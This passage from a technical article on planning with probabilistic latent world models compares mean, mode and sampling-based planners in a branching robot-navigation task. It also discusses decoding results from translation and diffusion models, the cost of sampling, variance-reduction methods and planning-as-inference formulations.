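The single-Gaussian planner had the opposite problem because it could represent the two branches only as one broad bell curve, even though its network had about as many parameters as the mixture's trajectory predictor. With a start height of 0 and u = 0, a Gaussian with the correct mean and variance has a standard deviation of 0.24 at the halfway point and puts about 55% of its probability inside the obstacle, where neither branch goes.

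The planner steers further away to reduce this imaginary risk. Even with u at its limit of 0.55, the Gaussian puts about 10% of its probability inside the disc, although the nearer branch passes safely at 0.31. The average path at that limit has a length of about 1.43 before noise, which is consistent with the 1.454 that Huang measured, so the planner was probably choosing the most extreme action available. It never collided, but its route was 25% longer than necessary.

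This failure is mild because an easy detour was available. In a walled corridor, a planner that predicts risk everywhere may have no acceptable action, or may choose between actions based on risks that do not exist.

The weighted-branch planner in the table represents each branch by one path and a probability, as a simple stand-in for Branch-JEPA, a world model that predicts a finite set of futures. Because the planner has no spread around its paths, it treats every gap as safe, however narrow. Suppose the start height is 0.04. With u = 0, the lower branch passes at −0.20, which is 0.02 from the disc, and by the same kind of hand calculation about 10% of runs collide. With u = −0.0275, about 0.3% would collide, and the path would be barely longer. The planner ignores the noise, so it has no reason to make this change. On average it collided in 6.0% of runs, with a standard deviation of 3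 percentage points across seeds.

The three planners that sampled from the full mixture all performed nearly as well as the planner that used the simulator. The one with a limit on collision probability collided most often of the three, at 0.95%. Its rule does not reward reducing the predicted probability of a collision further once it is under 5%. The planner that minimised average cost, which counts every predicted collision, had a collision rate of 0.25%. The CVaR planner's rate was 0.16%, with a path 0.4% longer. The differences in true cost between the last two are smaller than the variation between seeds.

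Good planning here did not require very accurate probabilities. The mixture model in the table had an extra training objective, which encouraged its direct prediction of a later state to agree with a prediction built up step by step. This objective increased the average error in the branch probabilities from 1.6 to 5.4 percentage points, but the collision rate was 0.25% with or without it. At the best action, both branches avoid the obstacle, so it matters little which is more likely. In a task where every action risks a bad branch, the same error could change the decision.

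### How far the result goes

Huang built this simulator so that outcomes branch, and the obstacle sits where the two branches separate. The model receives the robot's two-dimensional position directly, without a camera or encoder, and Huang lists the lack of tests on natural video and real robots as a limitation. The 55.6% therefore shows how large the error can be but doesn't measure how often it happens in practice.

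The advantage of a mixture also depends on how far apart the branches are. Huang varied this spacing in the prediction experiment described earlier. The table gives each network's energy distance from the true distribution, where lower is better.

| Distance between branch centres | Distance in standard deviations of the noise | Single Gaussian | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.0007 | 0.0008 |
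| 0.2 | 1.7 | 0.0011 | 0.0015 |
| 0.5 | 4.2 | 0.0069 | 0.0011 |
| 1.0 | 8.3 | 0.0391 | 0.0010 |
| 2.0 | 16.7 | 0.1379 | 0.0012 |
| 2.5 | 20.8 | 0.1913 | 0.0022 |

Two Gaussians with the same spread merge into a single peak when their centres are less than two standard deviations apart. In the first two rows, the future does not really branch, and the mixture does not help. More noise within each branch has a similar effect. With the centres 2.5 apart, raising the noise from 0.12 to 0.8 reduced the single Gaussian's energy distance from 0.191 to 0.014. The gap also narrows when one branch is much more likely than the other, but only modestly over the range Huang tested.

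Planning on a single path can still be unsafe when branches overlap enough to make a mixture unnecessary. Suppose the navigation task had no branches, only the vertical noise of 0.018. A planner that used the mean path would choose u = 0.1925, the first candidate that clears the disc, and would collide in about 35% of runs. Sampling from a single Gaussian would fix this, because the planner would then move two candidates further out and almost never collide.

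### The likeliest step and the likeliest path

In the navigation task, the most likely future was clear because the two branches had equal spread. Often it is not clear, and a planner can get different "most likely futures" from the same distribution.

Suppose the next state is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. From A, the system moves to one of three further states with equal probability. From B, it always moves to one particular state. A planner that predicts the most likely state at each step predicts A and then one of A's three successors, a path with probability 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2. The most likely two-step path goes through B and has probability 0.4.

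Choosing the most likely outcome at each step and choosing the most likely whole path can lead to opposite decisions. If every path through A costs 0 and the path through B, which has probability 0.4, costs 10, the true average cost is 4. The step-by-step mode gives 0, and the mode over whole paths gives 10.

Neither the step-by-step mode nor the most likely path is a good guide to what will happen first. The step-by-step mode starts with the likelier first state, A, but then follows a path that occurs only 20% of the time. The most likely path begins with B, which occurs only 40% of the time. The most likely future begins with A when the horizon is one step and with B when it is two, even though the probabilities of A and B have not changed.

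Which path is most likely also depends on how much detail the model records. If A's three successors differ only in something irrelevant to the task, such as the position of a shadow, a model that ignores that detail merges them into one path with a probability of 0.6. The most likely path then goes through A. The average cost is 4 whether or not the model records the detail.

The same problem arises when language models choose words. *Greedy search* takes the most probable next word each time. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of text-generation methods, points out that this can miss very probable text that begins with a less probable word. *Beam search* reduces the problem by keeping and extending several partial texts.

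Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, measured how often greedy and beam search miss the most probable translation. They devised an exact search that discards a partial translation once its probability falls below that of the best complete one found so far, since adding words can only lower it further. In translating 2,169 English sentences into German, greedy search missed the most probable translation 73.6% of the time. Beam search missed it 57.7% of the time when it kept 10 partial translations, and 53.6% when it kept 100. *Jam or Cream First?* (2022) found fewer misses for German-to-English translation, but the rate stayed around 20% for very large beams.

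A world model that chooses one branch for a whole trajectory, as Huang's mixture network does, avoids some of this difficulty because each weight applies to a complete path. A model that predicts one step at a time has no weights for complete paths, so finding its most likely path requires a search.

### The mode depends on the coordinates

Probability density is probability per unit of length (or volume), so stretching the units unevenly changes the density and can move the mode of a continuous quantity, even though the distribution of real outcomes stays the same.

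For example, suppose a robot slides some distance X after braking, and the natural logarithm of X in metres, Y = ln X, follows a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The mode of Y is 0, which corresponds to a distance of 1 metre. The density of X itself is

p(x) = (1/x) × φ(ln x),

where φ is the Gaussian density and the factor 1/x comes from the change of units. This is highest at ln x = −1, so the mode of X is e⁻¹, or about 0.37 metres.

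If a wall stands half a metre ahead, a planner that uses the mode in metres predicts that the robot will stop in time, but a planner that uses the mode of the logarithm predicts a collision. The true probability of a collision is 76% on either scale.

The mean also depends on the scale. The mean of Y corresponds to 1 metre, whereas the mean of X is 1.65 metres. The median is 1 metre on both scales, but only because X is a single number and the logarithm preserves order. A latent state made of many numbers has no equally simple median.

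The most likely state in a latent world model depends on the coordinates its encoder learns, which nobody chooses by hand. Two encoders can carry exactly the same information, with one's output a smooth, nonlinear stretching of the other's, but their most likely latent states will generally correspond to different physical outcomes. A linear change of coordinates does not cause this problem, because the most likely state under one encoder still maps to the most likely state under the other.

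The probability that the robot hits the wall and the total probability of a branch do not depend on the choice of coordinates. Neither does the average cost, provided that the cost assigns the same value to the same physical outcome. The location of the peak inside a branch does depend on the coordinates, which is another reason, besides the one in the pillar example, to compare branches by their weights and not by their peak densities.

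### The mode is unlike a typical outcome

Even with a single peak and fixed coordinates, the most likely outcome can be very different from typical outcomes. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, and we toss it 100 times. The most probable sequence is all heads, but its probability is about 6.5 × 10⁻²³. Typical sequences have around 60 heads. Each is much less probable than the all-heads sequence, but there are so many that together they account for nearly all the probability.

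A Gaussian with many dimensions behaves the same way. Take 1,000 independent numbers, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The mode is the point where all of them are zero. The squared distance of a random draw from the mode averages 1,000, so the typical distance is about √1,000 ≈ 31.6. The standard deviation of the distance is only about 0.7, so almost every draw lies between 29.5 and 33.7 from the mode. The density at the mode is about e⁵⁰⁰ times the density at a typical draw, yet draws near the mode practically never occur.

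Planners often work with a thousand dimensions, since a trajectory of 50 steps with 20 latent numbers per step has that many. The effect of planning with only the mode, the single most likely trajectory, depends on the cost function. If the cost is the distance to a goal along one coordinate, the other 999 numbers have no effect. If the cost adds up something over all of them, such as vibration or energy use, the mode can greatly underestimate it. For a standard Gaussian over the 1,000 numbers and a cost equal to the sum of their squares, the mode gives a cost of 0, while the true average is 1,000. This error can change which action the planner chooses if some actions cause more vibration than others.

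The effect appears even in Huang's 12-step task. With u = 0 and a start height of 0, the centre line of either branch is 1.13 long. The paths the robot actually takes average about 1.16, because random errors make them slightly jagged. The most likely path is smoother and shorter than nearly all real paths.

### What text and image models show

Text models provide some of the clearest evidence that the mode can be a poor output. In the translation study described above, an empty translation was the most probable output for 51.8% of sentences. Beam search, which often failed to find the mode, scored 30.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while exact search scored 2.1. Empty modes were more common for long sentences, and almost every sentence longer than 40 tokens (words or word pieces) had one. A larger model still had an empty mode for 25.8% of sentences. Stahlberg and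 Byrne blamed the models, which they thought failed to account for whether a translation conveyed the content of the source.

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, blamed the choice of the mode, the single most likely translation, instead. They drew 1,000 random translations of each sentence from models for several language pairs. These matched human translations reasonably well in length and word use, while beam search strayed from them. An empty translation appeared among the 1,000 samples for between 3% and 33% of sentences, depending on the language pair and the test data, and when it appeared, it did so about 1.2 times on average. For the languages with little training data, 1,000 samples covered less than 1% of the total probability on text from outside the training domain. Because any one translation had so little probability, Eikema and Aziz called the mode "essentially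 arbitrary".

Their alternative, *minimum Bayes risk decoding*, was close to planning on average cost. It draws a set of translations, compares each with all the others, and outputs the one with the highest average similarity. An empty translation does badly because it resembles none of the rest. With 30 samples, the method matched beam search overall on METEOR, another measure of similarity to human translations. It scored higher than beam search for the languages with little data (26.0 against 24.3 on the test sets) and lower for German and English (34.4 against 37.1).

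A single random translation did considerably worse than beam search, averaging 22.4 compared with 28.6. So the study does not support replacing the most likely future with one random future. The benefit came from comparing candidates against many samples.

Eikema and Aziz also note that choosing the mode is a case of minimum Bayes risk, with a score of 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else. The mode is the right choice only for a planner that values outcomes the same way. In most physical tasks, a near miss is almost as good as an exact match, and some misses are much worse than others.

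*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) showed that even a perfectly trained model can have a bad mode, meaning that its most probable output is bad. Suppose a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, and one training example in a trillion is instead one of 10 bad texts. Each bad text is still far more probable than any particular good abstract, because the good abstracts share their probability among so many. The perfect model's mode is therefore a bad text, although a random sample would be bad only once in a trillion draws. For a short sentence with 20 good translations and 10 bad ones, the bad texts would have to make up more than a third of the data before one of them became the mode.

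The measurements fit this explanation. As inputs got longer, the empty translation became less probable but was more often the single most likely output, because the number of valid translations grew faster than the empty translation's probability fell. For LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model from Meta, the most likely output was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. The share was 16% and 7.7% for two versions tuned to follow instructions. Most of the prompts where the original model's most likely output was not empty asked for a fact with a single answer.

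Yoshida and colleagues also found that the mode was usually good once they fixed the output length. The most probable translation of exactly 12 tokens, for instance, was nearly always fluent and relevant. The closest equivalent for a planner is to use the peak of each branch, weighted by the branch's probability, instead of the highest peak overall. The weighted-branch planner in the navigation task did this, and it avoided most of the collisions but not those caused by noise within a branch.

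*Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) reports that text in which a model repeats itself in a loop had surprisingly low perplexity, meaning the model assigned it high probability. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, argues that always choosing the most probable word, as greedy search does, is not desirable. Greedy search is still widely used, and it can work well when there is only one good answer.

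The same problem occurs with continuous outputs such as images. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) built a sampler for diffusion models, which create an image by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. The sampler steers towards images with high probability density. Starting from partly noisy images, it always produced images with higher density than 512 ordinary samples at each noise level. But its images were unrealistic. They were blank, cartoon-like or blurry, depending on the noise level at which steering began, although the training data contained no cartoons. Blurring photographs of faces always raised their density, and more blur raised it further. High-density images lacked detail, much as the most likely path in the navigation task lacks the small errors of a real one.

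These results do not carry over directly to every planner that uses one future. Most of them concern models that produce every detail of a text or image, whereas a latent world model discards many details before predicting. Planners also do not always use the mode. In *VJEPA*, Huang described the JEPA world models that existed in January 2026 as uniformly deterministic. Such models predict something close to a mean or median. The problems with the mode arise when a planner has a full distribution and reduces it to its most likely point.

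Random samples also have a weakness, because they reproduce noise in the training data. In another example from Yoshida and colleagues, a model learns from 100-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of being misspelled. A typical sample has about 10 mistakes, and only about one in 38,000 has none. The most probable story has no mistakes, because each word is more likely to be spelled correctly than not. A world model trained on jittery sensor data could have the same problem, since its samples would reproduce the jitter as if the robot were shaking.

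## Sampling many futures: the procedure, the number of samples and the cost

A planner can estimate the expected cost of an action by running the world model many times from the same state, drawing new random outcomes each time, and averaging the costs. This works for any cost function and any shape of predictive distribution, including cases where planning on the mean or the mode fails. The computation grows with the number of candidate plans, the number of futures per plan and the length of each future.

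### The procedure

In *VJEPA*, Huang describes sampling for planning with a latent world model. Written out in full, one planning decision has six steps:

1. The encoder turns the latest observations into the current latent state z₀.
2. The planner proposes N candidate sequences of H actions.
3. For each candidate, the planner produces M rollouts. Each rollout starts at z₀, draws a next state z₁ at random from p(· | z₀, a₁), draws z₂ from p(· | z₁, a₂), and continues to step H.
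4. The planner adds up the cost along each rollout, which gives M total costs per candidate.
5. It combines those M costs into one score. A risk-neutral planner takes the average. Others use the share of rollouts that end in a collision, or the average of the worst tenth.
6. The planner executes the first action of the candidate with the best score, observes the new state and starts again.

A planner that refines its candidates over several rounds, as the cross-entropy method does, repeats steps 2 to 5 in each round.

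Raising N lets the planner search more plans, and raising M lets it judge each plan more accurately. The pseudocode in *VJEPA* samples a single random rollout for each candidate and keeps the candidate with the lowest cost, so it favours plans whose one rollout happened to go well.

### How many futures are enough

If the cost of one rollout has standard deviation s, the average cost over M independent rollouts has a standard error of s/√M. Halving the standard error therefore takes four times as many rollouts.

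A planner can tolerate less error when the candidates' expected costs are closer. The robot can drive past the pillar, at a cost of 0 with probability 0.6 and 3 with probability 0.4, or wait at a cost of 2. Driving is better by 0.8 on average, and s is 1.47. A planner that draws one future for driving will wrongly wait 40% of the time. With 10 futures, it errs 5.5% of the time, when at least seven of them have a cost of 3. With 30, it errs less than once in a thousand decisions. But if waiting cost 1.3, driving would be better by only 0.1 on average, and the planner would need nearly 600 futures to reduce its error rate to 5%.

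Rare branches are harder. The chance that M futures include at least one example of a branch with probability p is

1 − (1 − p)^M.

| Probability of the branch | Chance of seeing it in 128 futures | Chance of seeing it in 512 futures | Futures needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 72% | 99.4% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 12% | 40% | 2,995 |

As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance takes about 3/p futures.

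Estimating a branch's probability accurately takes many more sampled futures than seeing the branch once. Suppose a branch with probability 1% has a cost of 100 and every other outcome has a cost of 0, so the true average is 1. With 128 futures, the planner misses the branch in 28% of its decisions and estimates a cost of 0. If it draws the branch once, the estimate is 0.78, and if it draws it twice, the estimate is 1.56. Estimating the probability with a standard error of a tenth of its value would take 9,900 futures.

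For the navigation task, Huang used 128 futures per candidate when averaging costs and 512 for CVaR, where the worst tenth is about 51 futures. One collision among 128 futures adds 8/128 = 0.0625 to a candidate's score, while steering straight ahead and steering by the next smallest amount differ by less than 0.002 in average path length. The choice among the best candidates therefore depends mostly on whether any of their sampled futures hit the obstacle. Sampling 128 futures was good enough because the best action seldom led to a collision. The planner that sampled from the simulator itself collided in only 0.18% of runs. If every action carried a risk of 1% or 2%, 128 futures would often rank the actions wrongly.

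### Keeping each future consistent

Sampling can also fail because the sampled futures are impossible. Suppose a model gives the right odds for two equally likely branches but redraws the branch at every step. In a 12-step future, each of the 11 steps after the first has an even chance of matching it, so on average one sample in 2¹¹ = 2,048 stays on one branch.

Drawing each step independently doesn't change the average total cost if that cost is a sum of separate costs for each step, because the average of a sum depends only on the distribution at each step. It matters when the cost depends on the whole trajectory. Suppose a robot must cross ground that is either firm all the way or soft all the way, with equal probability. Soft ground uses one extra unit of battery per step, and the robot stalls if it uses 10 or more extra units in 12 steps. A model that draws firm or soft ground afresh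 at every step predicts the right average, 6 extra units, but it puts the probability of stalling at only 79/4,096, or 1.9%, when the true probability is 50%.

The remedy is to draw the branch once and keep it. If a mixture has K branches with weights πₖ, and Nₖₕ is the Gaussian for branch k at step h, then a model that redraws the branch at each step multiplies sums:

p(z₁, …, z_H) = (Σₖ πₖ Nₖ₁(z₁)) × … × (Σₖ πₖ Nₖ_H(z_H)).

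A model with a shared branch variable sums products instead:

p(z₁, …, z_H) = Σₖ πₖ × Nₖ₁(z₁) × … × Nₖ_H(z_H).

Both formulas give the same distribution at any single step, so testing one step at a time cannot distinguish them. To sample from the shared version, the planner draws k with probability πₖ and then draws the whole trajectory from branch k. Training also changes, because one branch has to fit a complete observed trajectory.

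Huang compared the two versions on the synthetic video clips in which an object turns up, turns down or goes straight. The networks received four frames and predicted the next ten, with 12 numbers for each frame. Both versions used three components and nearly the same number of parameters. Huang judged consistency only on the last seven frames, where the three futures are far apart.

| Measure | Branch redrawn at every frame | One branch per trajectory |
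|---|---|---|
| Chance of switching between one frame and the next | 63.8% | 0% |
| Futures represented at each single frame | 100% | 100% |
| Futures with at least one consistent trajectory in 64 samples | 7.6% | 100% |
| Energy distance from the true trajectories | 0.625 | 0.015 |
| Error of the closest of 64 samples | 0.206 | 0.043 |

The switching rate is about what chance would produce, since independent redraws from three equally likely futures would switch two thirds of the time. Both networks estimated the branch probabilities to within about 1.5 percentage points, so the network that redraws had learned the right futures but combined them wrongly. Its whole trajectories were hardly better than those of a single Gaussian, which had an energy distance of 0.670.

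A step-by-step rollout can stay consistent without a shared variable if the state records which branch it is on. Once a robot is to the left of the pillar, the next predicted position will be on the left too. The rollout can become inconsistent when outcomes depend on something the state does not record, such as the softness of ground that the robot cannot measure.

A shared variable also has limits. Each component describes one complete trajectory, so modelling a person who may change their mind halfway requires extra components. Two independent left-or-right choices at different times require four components, and 12 such choices require 4,096. Huang's network also draws the noise within a branch independently at each step, which he calls a deliberately simple choice. Modelling a steady crosswind would require noise correlated from step to step.

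### Predicting the whole trajectory or one step at a time

A model can sample a future by predicting the whole trajectory at once (direct prediction) or by applying a one-step model repeatedly (composed prediction). If the process is Markov, meaning its future depends only on the present state, and the one-step model is exact, then composed prediction gives the true distribution, and a correct direct predictor must match it. This is the Chapman–Kolmogorov identity. With learned models, the two predictions usually disagree because they make different errors.

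Comparing the two distributions by formula is impractical because a one-step mixture with two components can produce four after two steps and 65,536 after 16. Huang instead draws samples from both predictors, measures the energy distance between them, and adds it to the training objective as a penalty. This pulls the composed prediction towards the direct one.

He tested the penalty on a simulated process whose state is made up of three numbers, two coordinates and a memory of recent turns. At each of 16 steps, the process turns up or down at random, with odds that depend on the state and the action. He trained two copies of a network from identical weights, only one of them with the penalty. The disagreement, averaged over horizons of 2 to 16 steps and scaled by the natural spread of outcomes, was 0.0204 without the penalty and 0.0172 with it, a reduction of about 16%. It was lower with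 the penalty in all five random seeds, but in only two of them when measured by maximum mean discrepancy, another measure of distance.

The disagreement did not grow with the horizon. Without the penalty, the unscaled distance fell from 0.0198 at 2 steps to 0.0075 at 16, because the process tends to settle into a lasting upward or downward trend. At 16 steps, the penalty did not change the disagreement.

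The penalty reduced the disagreement between the direct and composed predictions but did not make the predictions better. At 16 steps without the penalty, the composed prediction was closer to the true distribution (a distance of 0.0041) than the direct one (0.0060). The penalty treats the direct prediction as the reference, so it pulled the composed prediction towards a less accurate one, and the composed distance rose to 0.0064. These differences are not much larger than the variation between seeds.

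The ranking was reversed in the navigation task, where the direct predictor was more accurate than the composed one. Huang measured accuracy with the energy score, which compares a predicted distribution with actual outcomes and is lower for better predictions. The direct predictor scored 0.305, nearly as good as the simulator, while the composed one scored 0.381. With the penalty, the composed score improved to 0.374 and the direct score worsened to 0.308. A likely reason is that the robot's position early in the run does not fully reveal which branch it is on, so a one-step model has to predict the branch again. In the three-number process, by contrast, the state is constructed to contain all the information needed for prediction.

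A planner should therefore sample from whichever predictor better matches held-out trajectories. If the two predictors disagree, at least one is wrong, but both can be wrong even when they agree.

### Counting the cost

The navigation planner compares 41 candidate actions over 12 steps. For each type of model, the table shows how many trajectories the planner must score and how many times it must run a neural network to make one decision.

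| Planner | Trajectories to score | Network runs, direct model | Network runs, step-by-step model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One future (mean or mode) | 41 | 41 | 492 |
| Two branch means with weights | 82 | 41 | 984 |
| 128 sampled futures | 5,248 | 41 | 62,976 |
| 512 sampled futures | 20,992 | 41 | 251,904 |

With the direct mixture model, the network runs once per candidate and outputs the weights, centres and spreads of complete trajectories. Extra samples then cost only random numbers and evaluations of the cost function. With a step-by-step model, every sampled future needs its own run at almost every step. (The last column slightly overstates the sampled rows, because all the rollouts of one candidate can share the first prediction. The 984 assumes that the model picks a branch once and follows it.)

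The compute needed also depends on the size of the network. Huang's direct predictor has about 30,000 parameters, so 5,248 trajectories take little compute. The largest RoboJEPA model has 8 billion parameters.

Refinement rounds multiply these numbers. A cross-entropy planner that scores 4,500 candidates per decision would need 576,000 rollouts if it drew 128 futures for each. Du, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ELVIS*, describe a planner for camera-based control that keeps several bell curves over action sequences, because a single curve tends to average incompatible plans. Its number of rollouts is the number of curves times the candidates per curve times the rounds. They also note that planners working from images often look only 3 to 5 steps ahead, largely because longer rollouts take more computation and are less reliable.

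Diffusion models multiply the number of network runs again, because they need several passes to remove the noise from each predicted frame. With 10 passes per frame, the 62,976 network runs in the table would become 629,760. *Horizon Imagination* (Cohen, Nabati and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of passes by denoising several future frames at the same time, starting on later frames before the earlier ones are finished. It uses 16 denoising steps for 32 frames, while the usual frame-by-frame method needs at least 32. Agents trained this way did as well as before on four Atari games and four tasks in Craftium, a 3D environment. Training on Atari took about 19 hours instead of 27. The time did not halve because other parts of the training did not change.

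A graphics card can process many candidates and futures in parallel, but it has to compute rollout steps, denoising passes and refinement rounds in sequence. The delay before the robot can act therefore depends mainly on the number of steps, passes and rounds, until N × M becomes too large for the hardware to handle at once.

*PRISM* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured this delay for a robot planner with a JEPA world model. One decision took about 210 milliseconds on an RTX 5090, a high-end graphics card. The planner scored 128 candidates in each of 30 rounds, predicting a single five-step future for each candidate, for a total of 3,840 rollouts and 150 sequential prediction steps. With 128 futures per candidate, there would be 491,520 rollouts. A decision would then take about 27 seconds if the time grew in proportion, but the actual time would depend on how much spare capacity the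 card has.

Wang and colleagues also ran the planner on a Franka robot arm that pushed a T-shaped block. The planner used 300 candidates, 30 rounds and three prediction steps, and the arm replanned every half second. A hundredfold increase in computation would be hard to fit into half a second, so a planner of this kind that samples futures has to reduce computation somewhere.

### Using the branches directly

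If the model outputs whole-trajectory branches, the expected cost splits into a weighted sum:

E[C] = Σₖ πₖ E[C | branch k].

The least compute-intensive way to use this is to score only the mean trajectory of each branch and weight its cost by πₖ. This takes 82 trajectories in the navigation task, and the planner cannot miss a rare branch that the model has found. However, it ignores the spread within each branch, so the weighted-branch planner collided more often in that task than the planner that sampled from the full mixture.

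A better compromise is *stratified sampling*, which draws a fixed number of futures inside each branch and weights each branch's average by the branch's probability. This removes the randomness in how often each branch comes up, leaving only the randomness within branches. In the pillar example, where only the side matters, one future per branch gives exactly 1.2. For the branch with probability 1% and cost 100, 64 futures inside the branch give a good estimate of what happens there, while 128 ordinary futures would reach that branch only 1.28 times on average.

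The method depends on the model giving each branch an accurate weight. If the network gives a 1% branch a weight of 0.5%, the planner gives that branch's cost half the weight it should have, however many futures it samples from the branch. The method also needs branches that span all the steps. A step-by-step mixture doesn't provide these, because two components per step make 4,096 possible sequences over 12 steps.

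### Moment matching

*Moment matching* replaces the predicted distribution at each step with a single Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance, and passes only those two quantities to the next step. It needs no random samples, so sampling error never affects the comparison between two candidates. It is exact for a quadratic cost at a single step.

But it discards the branches. In the pillar example, the matching Gaussian puts 38% of its probability inside the pillar and 24% to the right of it, so the predicted cost of driving is 0.38 × 10 + 0.24 × 3 ≈ 4.5. Waiting costs 2, so the robot would choose to wait, even though the true cost of driving is 1.2.

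In *MDN-VJEPA*, Huang suggests that for long horizons the planner periodically compress the sampled futures into a mixture with a few components. He warns that this can merge low-probability branches, which are often the ones that matter for safety.

### Reusing the same random draws

A planner needs to know which candidate plan is better, and this is often easier to estimate than the cost of either one. If two plans' costs each have standard deviation s and a correlation of ρ, the difference in cost between one rollout of each has variance 2s²(1 − ρ). With independent draws, ρ is zero. If the planner instead uses the same random numbers for both plans, a method called *common random numbers*, and ρ rises to 0.95, the variance falls by a factor of 20 and the planner needs a twentieth as many futures to estimate the difference with the same accuracy.

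If a model has an upper and a lower branch, the planner can draw one number ω between 0 and 1 for each future and use it for every candidate, taking the upper branch whenever ω is below that candidate's probability for it. In the navigation task, with a start height of 0, the upper branch has probability 0.500 for u = 0 and 0.490 for u = 0.0275, so the two candidates take different branches in about 1% of futures. With separate draws, they would take different branches in half of them.

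Cohen and colleagues use the same idea to keep actions stable during denoising. Their policy chooses actions while the predicted frames are still noisy, and its probabilities shift as the frames become clearer. Drawing a new action at each denoising step makes the actions jump around, which destabilises the frames that depend on them. They therefore draw the random numbers once and reuse them, so that an action changes only when the probabilities have moved enough. In a simulation with 10 actions and 16 denoising steps, the action changed at most once on average with reused random numbers, but at more than half the steps with fresh draws. Agents trained with fresh draws performed substantially worse.

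Common random numbers do not improve the coverage of rare events, because a branch missing from the shared draws tends to be missing for every similar candidate. They also work only if the same random number leads to similar events under different candidates. In a mixture network, component 1 may mean "left" for one action and "right" for another, because nothing in training fixes the labels. The planner therefore has to match branches by their predicted outcomes.

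A planner can go further and keep one *fixed set of scenarios* for all candidates and all refinement rounds. The score then depends only on the actions, so random changes between rounds do not affect the search. However, the search can fit the plan to those particular scenarios. Suppose a robot stops just short of the nearest of 20 sampled obstacle positions. A new obstacle is equally likely to take any rank among the 21, so it will be nearer than all the sampled ones with probability 1/21, or 4.8%, even though the plan had no collisions in the 20 samples. With 128 scenarios the probability is 0.8%. Testing the chosen plan on new scenarios reveals this risk.

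A single plan that has to suit every scenario can also be too cautious, so some planners arrange scenarios in a tree and let later actions depend on what happens.

### Spending samples on close contenders

A few futures are enough to rule out most candidates, so a planner can save computation by drawing more only for the rest. In the navigation task, it could draw 16 futures for each of the 41 candidates and then 112 more for each of the best 10. That takes 656 + 1,120 = 1,776 trajectories instead of 5,248, and the best 10 still get 128 each.

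The first round can keep a risky candidate or eliminate a good one. A candidate with a 1% collision risk has an 85% chance of showing no collisions in 16 futures, but it still has to get through another 112 before the planner chooses it. A good candidate that happens to collide early is never reconsidered. This second mistake is serious when all the candidates carry some risk, because one collision in 16 futures adds 0.5 to the score and can eliminate the best plan.

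Better candidates also reduce the computation needed for planning. Wang and colleagues trained a small network to suggest actions from the world model's representations of the current image and the goal image, with an uncertainty estimate for each suggestion. The planner centres its search on these suggestions and narrows it where the uncertainty is low. With 32 candidates per round, it succeeded more often than the standard planner did with 128 on all four simulated tasks, by 8 to 35 percentage points. The network takes about 0.05 milliseconds per decision. Wang and colleagues used one predicted future per candidate, but the saved computation could be used to sample more, since 32 candidates with four futures each need the same 128 rollouts.

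### Moving the computation into training

A planner can also do the sampling before the robot has to act. Cohen and colleagues train a policy entirely on futures generated by their diffusion world model. Training averages over a very large number of these random futures, but each decision then takes one pass through the policy, without running the world model. The world model has 67 million parameters, while the policy and value networks have 7.5 million combined.

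A planner with a learned value function can simulate only a few steps and add the function's estimate of everything after them, so one network evaluation replaces many long sampled futures. Du and colleagues train several value networks, using their average estimate to judge how promising a predicted state is and their disagreement to judge how uncertain it is. Where the sum of the two is high, their planner relies more on the value estimate at that state and less on the simulated steps beyond it.

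A policy or value function is less flexible than a sampling planner. When Huang raised the collision penalty from 2 to 16, the planner needed no retraining because it only had to score its futures differently. A policy or value function trained with the old penalty would need retraining.

A trained network also makes mistakes that a search could correct. On a task where a simulated arm has to reach a target position, Wang and colleagues measured a 7% success rate when they executed their network's suggested actions without planning, and 60% when the planner searched around the same suggestions with 32 candidates. In a navigation task with two rooms, the rates were closer, at 76% and 82%.

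## Planners that count on favourable outcomes

A planner should choose its actions but not their outcomes. Some searches choose both, so they select plans that work only with luck. This can happen even when the predictive distribution is accurate. The same error appears in planners that look for the most probable successful future or sample too few futures, and in sequence models that generate actions to match a high score.

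### Planning as inference

Some planners treat choosing actions as a probability problem. They multiply the probability of each future by a factor that grows with its reward, then look for the actions with the most weight. Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024) point out in *What type of inference is planning?* that "planning as inference" refers to several different calculations.

Suppose a is a sequence of actions, x is the sequence of states that follows, and R(x, a) is the total reward. The weight of a future is P(x | a) × exp(λR(x, a)), where λ is a positive number, the *reward weight*. The calculations differ in what they do with these weights:

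- *Joint MAP* picks the actions and the future together. Its value is (1/λ) × max over x and a of log[P(x | a) exp(λR(x, a))].
- *Marginal MAP* picks a fixed sequence of actions and adds up the weights of all the futures that may follow it. Its value is (1/λ) × max over a of log Σₓ P(x | a) exp(λR(x, a)).
- *Planning inference* picks a policy π, which can choose each action after seeing the current state. Its value is (1/λ) × max over π of log E[exp(λR)], where E is the average over the futures that π leads to.
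- *Marginal inference* picks nothing and adds up the weights of all futures and all action sequences. Its value is (1/λ) × log Σₓ,ₐ P(x | a) exp(λR(x, a)).

The values always satisfy

joint MAP ≤ marginal MAP ≤ planning ≤ marginal.

Joint MAP keeps only the largest term of the sum that marginal MAP computes in full. The best policy does at least as well as the best fixed sequence of actions, because a fixed sequence is a special case of a policy. Marginal inference also gives a lower value than marginal MAP when it averages over action sequences instead of summing over them.

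If the environment is deterministic, the first three values are equal because each action sequence has only one possible future. Marginal MAP is the hardest of the four values to compute, although it lies between two easier ones. In an ordinary decision problem with a manageable number of states, planning inference reduces to value iteration, a standard method that works backwards from the last step.

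### A gamble that looks like a good plan

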